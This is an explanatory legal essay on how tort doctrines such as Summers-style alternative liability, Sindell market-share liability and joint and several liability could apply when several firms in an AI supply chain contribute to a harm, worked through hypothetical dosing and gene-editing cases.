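# Tort Doctrines for Uncertain Causation and Multiple Defendants, Applied to AI Supply Chains

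## Why causation is hard to prove when several firms built the AI system

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused it. The claimant normally has to prove causation against each defendant separately. This is hard with AI systems because a single system usually combines the work of several firms. One supplies data, another trains a model, a third trains that model further for a narrower job, and a fourth deploys it. A person injured by the system may be certain that it caused the injury but have no way to show which firm's mistake was responsible.

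Judges have relaxed the requirement to prove causation in cases involving a hunting accident (*Summers v Tice*, 1948), a drug whose maker the victim could not identify (*Sindell v Abbott Laboratories*, 1980), and asbestos disease (*Fairchild v Glenhaven*, 2002). Whether those exceptions can help people harmed by AI depends on what they cannot prove.

### The firms behind one system

Suppose a hospital uses a dosing assistant, a program that reads a patient's record and proposes a dose. Firm A trained the underlying general-purpose model. Firm B fine-tuned it for prescribing by training it further on medical records bought from firm D. The assistant proposes ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, a nurse gives it, and the patient bleeds badly.

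Everyone in the chain may have been careless. A's tests showed that its model sometimes dropped decimal points, and A released it without fixing the problem or warning about it. D sold records in which clerks had made the same mistake. B never tested the finished product on doses with decimals, and the hospital had stopped asking a pharmacist to check each proposal.

Real supply chains are often longer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also includes infrastructure providers that supply chips and cloud computing, and intermediaries that label data or monitor models. But the choices of the four actors in the example shape an output most directly. The table shows what each of them controls and what each tends not to know. The division of control follows the layers of design decisions in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert,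 2026).

| Actor | In the example | Controls | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | D | Selection, cleaning and labelling of records | How later firms train on the records, and for what use |
| Model developer | A | Training objective, architecture, general training data, safety training | The uses to which customers put the model |
| Fine-tuner | B | Further training, choice of specialist data, tests of the adapted model | A's training data and A's internal test results |
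| Deployer | The hospital | Which patients and staff use the system, instructions, human checks | Faults that A, B or D already knew about |

The gaps in the last column matter as much as the division of labour. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, note that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use them. The organisation at the end of the chain knows the use best but may not know about faults that others found earlier. Firms withhold some of this knowledge for commercial reasons. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) called the resulting limit an "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes as an actor's difficulty seeing beyond its own contractual partners. The patient has no contract with A, B or D and is entirely outside the horizon.

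### What the patient has to prove

The patient's most likely claim is in negligence. Under American law, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises (Choi, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, 2024). The breach must have caused the injury both in fact and "proximately", meaning that the connection was not too remote or unforeseeable. English law requires much the same elements. In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that a defect in the product, rather than careless conduct, caused the injury. That route is narrow in England, where the strict liability statute is likely to cover AI mainly when a manufacturer has built it into a physical product, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

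Courts normally decide causation in fact with the but-for test, under which the defendant's breach caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, a court finds causation because the pedestrian would have crossed unhurt if the driver had stopped.

The claimant has to prove only that causation is more likely than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A patient who proves the other elements of her claim recovers all of her damages if the probability of causation is 51%, and nothing if it is 49%.

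### Who pays when several defendants are liable

If the patient proves her case against more than one firm, the liability rule determines how much she can collect from each. Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole award from any one firm, which must then seek contributions from the others.

Several liability and joint and several liability produce different results when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose the award is $1 million and the court assigns 20% of the fault to A, 40% to B, 10% to D and 30% to the hospital. B is insolvent and uninsured. Under several liability, the patient receives $600,000 and loses B's $400,000 share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1 million from the hospital. The hospital then recovers $200,000 from A and $100,000 from D and bears the remaining $700,000,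 which is its own share plus B's.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes an intermediate rule, a modified form of joint and several liability in which only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be held liable for the whole award. No defendant in the example reaches 51%, so the patient again recovers $600,000. A long supply chain makes that result more likely because it spreads the fault over more firms. According to the same study, Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act divides fault between developers and deployers based on their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

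These rules apply among defendants whose liability the claimant has already established, so they do not supply missing proof of causation. Hilbert writes that under existing joint-and-several doctrine it is difficult to prove each party's proportional contribution when different companies supplied the data, trained the model, fine-tuned it and deployed it. The exact proportions matter less to the patient, because joint and several liability lets the defendants argue about them afterwards. Her difficulty is in first showing that a given firm's breach contributed to the harm at all.

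The patient can sometimes avoid most of this difficulty by suing the hospital alone. English law imposes a few "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes a similar example, in which an NHS Trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from it. The Trust and the developer then dispute causation in the contribution claim, and they can better afford experts than the patient can. Such duties are rare, however, and someone harmed by a shop's chatbot or a recruiter's screening tool may not be owed one.

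Contracts do not solve this problem either. Firms in the chain divide losses among themselves mainly by contract, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that these contracts allocate nothing to the person harmed. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability by contract to deployers who are less able to spot the risks.

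### The model and the breach

Without A's model, there would have been no assistant, no proposal and no overdose, so the model is a but-for cause of the injury. But this is trivial, since D's records, B's training run, the hospital's decision to buy the product and the chips in the data centre are but-for causes in the same sense.

Choi writes that the mere use of an AI system will often be enough to prove factual causation, as when a fully autonomous vehicle hits a highway barrier. That establishes that the driving system caused the crash, but not which of the firms behind it is liable, because a firm's breach must itself have caused the injury. The court therefore has to leave A's model in place and remove only A's carelessness. It must ask whether the model would still have proposed ten times the dose if A had tested and corrected it before B fine-tuned it on D's faulty records. Choi identifies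 this as the harder kind of case, in which the developer argues that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury.

The patient has to repeat this exercise for every firm, assuming the others acted as they actually did. If D had cleaned its records, would the fault in A's model have produced the error anyway? If B had run the missing tests, would they have exposed the problem, and would B have held the product back? If a pharmacist had looked at the proposal, would she have noticed the error?

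These are questions about events that never happened, and often the best available answer is a rate. Suppose the assistant makes this error in 3 of every 1,000 proposals, and would have made it in 2 of every 1,000 had A taken proper care. A's breach then accounts for one error in three. With nothing else to distinguish her case, the patient has a 33% chance that hers was the extra one, and her claim against A fails. If careful work would have cut the rate to 1 in 1,000, the figure is 67% and she succeeds. In general, with an actual error rate of r₁ and a rate of r₀ without the breach, the probability is (r₁ − r₀) / r₁, which passes one half only if the breach more than doubled the rate. (The formula assumes that better work by A would have removed errors without introducing new ones.)

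### How far harms can be traced

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) treats the but-for test as flexible enough for AI. It is a non-binding statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which publishes such statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the statement accepts that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened, but regards this difficulty as no more severe than in cases without AI. Experts could review the prompts and run different scenarios to see how the system reached its output. The statement still expects causation to be among the most heavily litigated issues.

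The experiments would help, but the further up the chain the alleged mistake lies, the harder it generally is to test what would have happened without it. Re-running the patient's record through the assistant can show how often the error occurs and which entries trigger it. Repeating B's fine-tuning on corrected records could show whether D's mistakes mattered, if the expert can obtain the right versions of A's model and B's training setup. Testing A's breach may require knowing how a differently trained base model would have behaved, and no such model exists. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A cheaper fix, such as a filter that A could have added, would be easier to test.

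Bengio and colleagues are more doubtful than the UKJT. They consider it uncertain whether existing liability frameworks suit general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Researchers often cannot explain how an input led to an output, and companies disclose little about their training data. A more basic obstacle, according to Hopkins and colleagues, is that different inputs can lead to the same output, so one cannot tell from a wrong dose alone whether D's bad records or A's bad training caused it.

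The two assessments are easier to reconcile than they appear. Courts managed to decide cases about older industrial diseases whose causes were also opaque, but often nobody could have supplied the missing evidence. Some of the missing evidence about AI is in company files, and court-ordered disclosure or a shift in the burden of proof might supply it. Hilbert favours shifting the burden by presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut that presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no safer reasonable design existed. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, a claimant should reach the jury without further evidence of breach. That would make it easier for the patient to bring her claim against A to a jury, but she would still have to prove that A's breach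 caused her overdose.

Plaintiffs have begun suing upstream firms. Hilbert recounts a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. Google had no direct part in deployment, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the foundational technology knowing the risks.

### Actors in series and in parallel

A, B, D and the hospital are actors in series because their work is combined in one system. Actors in parallel do the same kind of thing separately, and any one of them could have caused the harm. Suppose, for example, that the hospital had instead licensed complete dosing assistants from three rival firms, staff had used all three, and there was no record of which one made the fatal decimal error.

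If exactly one of the three rivals produced the dose, the probabilities that each did so must add up to 100%. If they are equal, each is 33% and the patient loses against all three, although one of them certainly did it. Evidence against one rival also helps to clear the others. In a series, the probabilities need not add up to 100%. The patient might show a 90% probability that a pharmacist would have caught the error and an 80% probability that clean records would have prevented it. Both breaches then pass the ordinary but-for test, and she needs no special doctrine. Alternatively, the probability for every breach might be below 50%, and possibly none of them made a difference.

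"The patient cannot prove causation" may describe three separate uncertainties. First, she may not know which of several parallel actors produced the harmful output. Alternative liability, from *Summers*, and market-share liability, from *Sindell*, both address this uncertainty about identity.

The claimant may know exactly which firms worked on the system but be unable to show that a particular firm's breach made any difference. She faces this problem in her claim against A when the error rate rises from 2 to 3 in 1,000, and it is typical when firms contribute in series. The material-increase-in-risk rule from *Fairchild* addresses this problem.

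Or she may be able to show that several breaches together produced the harm, but not how much each added. A separate English rule, material contribution to damage, is relevant here. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the UKJT's illustration of two waste plants, one run by people and the other using AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution past a threshold. If both discharges were needed to cross the threshold, each was a but-for cause and the ordinary test works. The test fails if either discharge would have been enough alone, because each operator can argue that the river would have been polluted anyway. A and D could make the same argument if the flaw in A's model and the slips in D's records were each enough to produce the wrong dose.

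Actual supply chains can mix these patterns. Reed and colleagues note that firms adapting a model may work in sequence or in parallel within one chain, and that a risk may arise from how components interact rather than from any single firm's decision. If B's product switched between base models from two rival developers without recording which one it used, the patient would have to find out which developer's model generated the recommended dose. She would still have to prove that that developer's carelessness changed the recommendation.

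## Alternative liability when any of several negligent firms could be the cause

American courts make an exception to the usual burden of proof when a claimant knows that one of two careless parties injured her but not which one. This exception is called alternative liability, and its leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948), which arose from a quail hunt.

### The two hunters

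Charles Summers went hunting in November 1945 with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Summers walked up a hill, so the three men stood at the points of a triangle. Tice flushed a quail, which rose about ten feet and flew between Summers and the other two. Tice and Simonson could both see Summers clearly, and both fired toward him from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the upper lip.

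The trial judge found both men negligent but could not tell who had hit Summers, because they had used the same gauge of shotgun and the same size of shot. Most of the damages were for the eye, and the pellet that hit it could have come from only one gun. With no evidence to distinguish the two men, each had a 50% chance of being responsible, just short of the "more likely than not" standard.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the judgment against both men. It reasoned that both had wronged Summers and had together left him unable to identify which of them had injured him. If one could escape liability for lack of proof, so could the other, and Summers would recover nothing. The court therefore required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the full damages, and the court left them to divide the amount between themselves.

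Courts in earlier hunting cases had reached the same result by treating the hunters as acting "in concert". The California court thought this strained the idea of concerted action and relied on the unfairness to the victim instead. This reasoning makes the decision more useful against AI firms, since rival developers rarely act in concert.

The court also observed that defendants can usually explain an accident better than the victim can. It compared the case to *Ybarra v. Spangard*, in which it had allowed a patient injured while unconscious to sue everyone connected with his operation. This argument hardly applied to the hunters, who probably knew no more than Summers did about whose pellet had hit him. It applies better to AI firms because they often hold the logs, test results and old model versions.

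### The conditions of the modern rule

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" that summarise American common law. Section 28(b) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a proposed final draft, sets four conditions for shifting the burden of proof:

- The claimant proves that each defendant committed a tort that exposed her to a risk of physical harm.
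- She proves that the tortious conduct of at least one of them caused her harm.
- She sues all of them.
- She cannot reasonably prove which one caused the harm.

Each defendant must then prove that its conduct was not the cause. A defendant that offers no evidence loses on causation.

Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing assistant with two AI agents, one from firm X and one from firm Y, which send orders directly to the pharmacy. Both firms negligently configured their agents without a maximum dose. One agent orders ten times the correct dose of blood thinner, and the patient bleeds badly. The agents shared a login, and the hospital has lost the log that would show which one sent the order.

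This case meets all four conditions. Both firms were careless, and a maximum-dose limit would have blocked the order whichever agent sent it, so one firm's breach must have caused the injury. The patient can sue both firms, and she has no way to recover the log. Unless X or Y proves that it did not cause the injury, she can collect her full damages from either.

Small changes to the facts would defeat her claim. If a doctor might have typed the order using the same login, perhaps neither firm's breach caused the injury. If a third negligent firm's agent also had access and the patient cannot sue that firm, she has not sued everyone who might be responsible. The rule would also not apply if X had taken reasonable care, even if its agent might have sent the order. Because the draft covers only physical harm, it would not help someone who lost money to one of two trading agents.

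Experts might be able to show which agent more likely caused the injury by testing both. Suppose X's agent makes this error in 6 of every 1,000 orders and Y's in 2 of every 1,000, and both handled the same number of orders. The probability that X's agent sent the order that injured the patient is then 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. If the court accepts these figures, the patient can win against X under the ordinary rule and Y can clear itself.

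With three equally error-prone agents, however, each firm could argue that there was a 67% chance its agent had not sent the order. If that were enough to discharge the burden, all three would escape liability. To prevent this, a court would have to require evidence about each firm's own agent and not let a firm rely on the number of other suspects.

No court appears to have applied alternative liability to an AI harm. The best-known early suits raise a different problem, because the families know which chatbot was involved. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, another case over a teenager's suicide, the dispute is about whether the chatbot caused the death at all. OpenAI has responded that the boy had a pre-existing mental illness, according to Ramakrishnan.

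Victims of a cyberattack could face the same problem as Summers. Ramakrishnan points out that they may struggle to show which model the attacker used, especially if its developer released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. A developer that provides access through its own servers can log what users do. The causation requirement therefore gives developers a reason to release the weights, which is the riskier choice. If the victims could narrow the possibilities to two negligently released models, alternative liability would remove that reason.

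### Why firms in series are harder to fit

In the original dosing example, A trained the model, and B fine-tuned it on records from D. Suppose that only one of them may have been careless. Perhaps A released a model that drops decimal points, D sold faulty records, or B skipped its tests, but the patient cannot prove which. The burden of proof stays with her because she cannot show that each firm committed a tort, whereas both hunters had fired towards Summers. Shifting the burden here could make a careful firm pay for someone else's mistake.

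Even if she proves that all three firms were careless, she must still show that at least one breach made a difference, since the assistant might have proposed the wrong dose anyway. She may be able to do this by combining the evidence. Suppose the probability that a firm's breach made a difference is 40% for A, 40% for B and 30% for D. She loses against each firm separately. But if the three probabilities are independent, the probability that at least one breach made a difference is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7), or about 75%.

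They may well not be independent. If B's and D's breaches could have mattered only in cases where A's did too, the combined probability is just 40%. An expert would therefore have to test the effect of correcting the firms' mistakes together as well as one at a time. *Summers* offers little guidance on whether a court would accept such a calculation, because one of the two hunters had undoubtedly shot the victim.

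### Ways to prove that each firm was at fault

Product liability law may make the first condition easier to meet, because a claimant can sometimes hold a supplier liable for a defective product without proving carelessness. Under American law, a component supplier is generally liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into a product and the integration made the product defective.

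Beatriz Botero Arcila's article *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the law on components and raw materials to AI. It proposes that courts consider each firm's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, and the context in which the system was deployed. It also proposes that they ask whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and how far the supplier participated in the harmful outcome. In the dosing example, A could probably fix a general problem with decimals most efficiently. D is easier to blame if it knew that B was building a prescribing tool than if it sold the records for general research.

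But excusing a supplier can weaken the claim against the others. If D is not liable for its faulty records, the patient must rule out that those records alone caused the overdose. Otherwise, she cannot show that a breach by A or B caused it.

D's records also might not count as a product. In *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues advised the EU not to extend product liability to the regular supply of data that products need, such as maps for navigation systems. Models have a better chance of qualifying in the United States. Raqda Sayidali recounts that in the Character Technologies case, the court treated the chatbot as a product and allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the family still had to prove its case.

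Ramakrishnan proposes another approach, which is to infer negligence from the error itself. This would extend *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. One traditional version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control is a poor guide to whether a model's developer was negligent, and would rather ask whether the model malfunctioned. A model might count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety.

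Proposing ten times the right dose would probably violate such an expectation. If so, the patient would not need expert evidence that A was negligent. This could matter a great deal, because many of the experts who understand the most advanced models have professional or financial ties to the companies that build them.

But the proposal is mainly about developers. Extending the inference to A, B and D together would mean presuming that all three firms were careless, based on an error that any one could have caused alone. *Ybarra* gives the patient some support, since that court allowed an inference against a whole surgical team. But the team treated one patient in one operation, whereas D may have sold its records years before anyone built the assistant.

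### Proposals to make linked firms liable together

The closest proposal to a *Summers* rule for AI drops the requirement that every defendant be at fault. It appears in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission. The proposal covers a "commercial and technological unit", meaning firms that cooperate to provide different parts of one system. The victim would have to show only that at least one part caused the damage in a way that gives rise to liability, not which part. All the potentially responsible firms in the unit would then be jointly and severally liable, much as American "common enterprise" liability treats closely linked companies as one.

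Firms could form a unit by contract, and a court could also infer one from joint or coordinated marketing, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. How closely the parts depend on each other technically would matter too. If A and B had jointly advertised the dosing assistant, the patient could probably treat them as a unit. D might fall outside the unit if it had only sold B one batch of records. The patient would then have to show that the fault lay in A's or B's part of the system, which is difficult if D's records might explain the error.

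The Expert Group also recommended that if a producer or operator fails to log information or hand it over, the court should treat as proven whatever the victim needed that information to prove. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the group for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing the substantive rules of liability. That criticism applies more to the rule on logs than to the proposal on commercial and technological units, which would change who has to pay.

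The EU never adopted the unit rule. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that did not include it, and later withdrew the proposal, as Mozilla (2025) reports. The revised Product Liability Directive makes firms jointly and severally liable, but only if each is already liable under it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US state legislatures published in July 2026, also stops short of the Expert Group's proposal. It would make developers, distributors and deployers of a defective frontier model jointly and severally liable, but only to the extent that their own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm. The patient would still have to prove causation against each firm. B would count as a distributor if it fine-tuned the model for resale, but a data seller such as D does not clearly belong to any of the three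 groups.

The bill does shift the burden of proof on who counts as the manufacturer. A frontier developer counts as the model's manufacturer unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning is not a substantial alteration. To avoid manufacturer status by blaming B's fine-tuning, A would therefore have to prove that the fine-tuning substantially altered the model and caused the harm. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If A could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference about whether the model was defective, although not directly about causation.

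### Whether a minor supplier should pay for everyone

The main objection to these rules is that a firm with little or no responsibility may have to pay for everyone. In the earlier $1 million example, A had 20% of the fault, B 40%, D 10% and the hospital 30%, and B was insolvent. If the patient collects the whole award from D, D can recover $200,000 from A and $300,000 from the hospital. D still pays $500,000, five times its share. Under the Expert Group's proposal, a firm in the unit might have to pay even if it did nothing wrong.

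Contribution rules can reduce this unfairness by spreading the insolvent firm's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a mock-juror study, cites *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California appeal. The court divided an insolvent party's share between the other two parties in proportion to their fault, so their shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Under the same approach, D would bear one-sixth of the $1 million, or about $167,000.

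Firms can also agree in advance who will bear such losses. If a smartwatch injures someone because of faulty third-party software, for example, Koch and colleagues would let the victim sue the watchmaker, which could then recover from the software developer, usually under an existing contract. But this solution depends on the firms being able to bargain on roughly equal terms. Large AI developers often push liability onto their customers, which is why the Future of Life Institute's bill would void clauses that require other firms in the chain to cover a frontier developer's liability.

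The objection is much weaker in the case of X and Y. Both firms were careless towards the patient, and if neither can prove that it didn't cause the harm, holding neither liable would leave the whole loss with the patient, who did nothing wrong.

### How jurors divide the fault

Joint and several liability also changes how much a victim loses when jurors blame someone who cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 American participants recruited online. Each judged two of four accidents, which involved a voice-cloning scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In the last round, participants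 learned how the law turns fault into damages, and a calculator showed the financial effect of their answers.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one accident. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave some of it to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%). But that figure includes every answer that didn't give the AI's whole share to the company, even if the participant only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for proportional scaling, there was a shift to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%), which is the better evidence that people were favouring the company.

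One participant initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the split became 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. The table shows what the victim of a $100,000 loss would collect if the user had no money.

| How the AI's 15% is reassigned | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
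| All to the company | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| As this participant did | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when the user cannot pay, but she still loses $15,000 because the participant moved 15% of the fault to her.

The researchers found no clear sign that jurors would invent a little fault to make a rich company pay for everything. Telling participants about joint and several liability raised the share of answers that put at least 1% of the fault on the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). The researchers recommend the rule for firms and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

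Each accident in the study involved only one AI company, so it is unclear how jurors would divide fault among A, B and D. The overdosed patient is in a better position than some of the study's victims, because she did nothing jurors could easily blame. Jurors who were lenient toward the AI firms would be more likely to blame the nurse who gave the dose, and the hospital would normally have to pay for its employee's negligence.

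## Market-share liability when the maker cannot be identified

Alternative liability normally requires the victim to sue everyone who might have caused her injury. She can do that with two hunters, or with two AI agents in one hospital, but rarely with a whole industry. Market-share liability lets a victim who knows what kind of product injured her, but not who made it, recover from several makers in proportion to their sales. The rule comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

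### A drug with 200 makers

Judith Sindell's mother took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that drug companies sold to prevent miscarriages. According to Sindell's complaint, the companies knew or should have known that DES could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Sindell developed a malignant bladder tumour, which surgeons removed, and she needed constant monitoring for further growths.

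About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock. The typical cancer took at least 10 to 12 years to appear, by which time few daughters could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. Sindell sued eleven companies, and her appeal concerned five of them.

She relied mainly on *Summers*. The companies replied that they knew no more than she did about who had made the pills. The court did not think this ruled out her claim, since the hunters had probably known no more than their victim. But it accepted another objection, that both hunters had been in court while most DES makers were not. Quite possibly none of the five companies had made the pills, and the company that had would escape liability.

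The court therefore adapted the rule by four votes to three, drawing on a proposal by a law student, Naomi Sheiner. A victim had to sue makers that together held a "substantial" share of the market. Each maker would pay according to its share unless it proved it could not have made the pills that injured her. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born. The court later held that suing a single maker with 10% of national sales was not enough.

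### How much each firm pays

The basic formula is:

payment = damages × market share

Suppose the victim's loss is $1,000,000 and she sues three firms with 50%, 25% and 15% of the market. They pay $500,000, $250,000 and $150,000, so she recovers $900,000. She bears the other $100,000 herself because firms she did not sue hold the remaining 10% of the market.

This result depends on several liability. The Supreme Court of California chose it over joint and several liability in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), as the lower courts had. If the firm with the 25% share is insolvent, the victim therefore recovers only $650,000.

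A firm with 25% of the market probably did not make the product that injured a particular victim. The justification for charging it anyway is that, over many cases, its total payments should roughly match the harm it caused. If 1,000 people each lose $1,000,000, a firm that supplied a quarter of an equally dangerous product probably caused about 250 of the injuries. Paying those 250 victims in full would cost it $250 million, and so would paying a quarter of the loss to all 1,000. This argument is much weaker for a one-off accident, because there are no other cases to even out the error.

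Courts disagree about which market to use. *Write This Down* (Page, 2019) found that most courts adopting market-share liability define the market as narrowly as the evidence allows, sometimes down to a single pharmacy. New York's highest court chose the national market in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989) and based liability on the risk each maker had created for the public. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy therefore had to pay even if it could prove that the victim's mother had not taken its pills.

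Page prefers the national market, partly because local records survive unevenly. Suppose one maker supplies 90% of the DES at one pharmacy and 10% at another of the same size, and a second maker supplies the rest. The daughter of one customer from each pharmacy sues for the same amount, but only the first pharmacy's records survive. The court assigns the first maker 90% of the damages in the first case and, for lack of evidence, 50% in the second. That maker pays 70% of the total, although it is responsible for only half the harm. The same could happen with AI if some hospitals kept logs of which model they had used and others did not.

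### Why courts rarely use the rule for other products

Only a few courts have extended market-share liability beyond DES. Rostron's *Beyond Market Share Liability* found only a handful of reported cases by 2004 that applied it to other products, including a petrol additive, a vaccine and asbestos brake pads. It also found that five other states had clearly adopted some version of the doctrine by then, and that the highest courts of another five had rejected it for all products.

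The usual obstacle is that the product must be "fungible", or interchangeable. Rostron points out that courts use this word in three ways, to mean that products do the same job, look the same, or are equally dangerous. The first two may explain why a victim cannot identify the maker, but only equal danger is essential to the formula. DES pills came in different colours, shapes and doses, but a milligram of one brand was as dangerous as a milligram of another, so a company with 5% of sales probably caused about 5% of the harm.

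Courts have often been strict about this condition. A New York court refused to apply the rule to lead paint because manufacturers used different amounts of lead. A California court allowed it for brake pads that were between 40% and 60% asbestos by weight, reasoning that the risks were similar enough. But another California judge argued that any variation should defeat the claim, and later plaintiffs had little success with the brake-pad court's approach.

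### Lior's case for using it on AI

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) argues that market-share liability suits AI despite this reluctance. A few very large companies dominate the industry, so a victim could reach a substantial share of the market by suing only some of them. Their models use similar methods. As with DES, some harms may take years to appear, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing. The threat of liability would also encourage companies to track the products they release.

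Suppose clinics use three rival AI programs to choose where to edit patients' genes. All three developers carelessly skip the same safety test. Years later some patients fall ill because a program chose an unsafe site, but the clinics have closed and nobody knows which program was used for which patient. This resembles the DES cases, except that the three programs are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Two models can share an architecture and still fail at very different rates because of their training data or safety training.

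Suppose the programs have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market, and the third chooses an unsafe site five times as often per use as either of the others. For every 60 injuries the first program causes, the second will cause 30 and the third will cause 50. The fair shares are therefore 60/140, 30/140 and 50/140, or about 43%, 21% and 36%. The table compares the payments for a $1,000,000 loss.

| Program | Market share | Relative failure rate | Payment by market share | Payment adjusted for risk |
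|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | $600,000 | $429,000 |
| Second | 30% | 1 | $300,000 | $214,000 |
| Third | 10% | 5 | $100,000 | $357,000 |

The unadjusted rule also weakens Lior's argument about records. The third developer pays $100,000 per victim when nobody can identify the program, but its products cause an average of $357,000 of each loss, so it is better off if its program stays untraceable. The other two developers have the opposite incentive, since good records would save them money.

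The condition of equal danger is easiest to meet when several companies supply copies of one model. Page suggests that market-share liability may be useful for 3D-printed goods that different firms make from the same blueprint. Cloud companies that host identical copies of an open-weight model are in a similar position. But if the model is defective, the victim knows who developed it and can sue that developer. She needs the market-share rule only for a claim against the hosts, and would have to show that they were all at fault for offering the model.

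### Dividing liability by risk

Rostron's answer to unequal danger is to adjust the shares. Market share is only one way to estimate how much harm each firm caused, and courts should use better evidence where it exists. Rostron calls this "proportional share liability". (The House of Lords also divided damages according to risk in *Barker v Corus*, an English asbestos case.)

Judge William Dreier tried this in *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about a childhood vaccine that allegedly caused brain damage. The manufacturers used different processes, and one, Eli Lilly, said that its vaccine was measurably safer. Dreier proposed starting with market shares and reducing the share of any manufacturer that proved a lower rate of injury. The Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed, partly because it feared that such liability would threaten the vaccine supply. In the gene-editing example, a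 court could make the same kind of adjustment using failure rates from the developers' test results.

In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, a jury awarded $4 million over a shooting in which the police never found the gun. It held three manufacturers liable according to their shares of the market for handguns of that calibre, which were 0.23%, 6.03% and 6.8%, so together they owed only about $520,000. New York's highest court later rejected the use of market shares because the manufacturers sold their guns in different ways and so contributed differently to the illegal market.

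Rostron, who had worked on the plaintiffs' side in some of the gun cases, proposes using police data instead. The federal firearms bureau traced more than 240,000 guns in fiscal year 2002, each connected with a suspected crime. Rifles and shotguns made up more than half of all guns sold but less than a quarter of those traced. A court could use each manufacturer's share of traced guns to divide liability for shootings in which nobody found the gun. Critics object that the police might choose to trace unusual guns. Rostron replies that about fifty large cities request a trace for every crime gun they recover.

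This method is attractive for open-weight models because their "market share" is hard to define. A developer that gives its model away has a zero share of revenue. Downloads are a poor substitute, since one person may download a model and never use it while another serves it to a million customers. The Supreme Court of Washington faced a milder version of this problem with DES, and let trial courts compare milligrams sold, revenue or another reliable measure. The closest equivalent for AI would be the number of times people used each model for the task that caused the harm, but there may be no record of uses on private computers.

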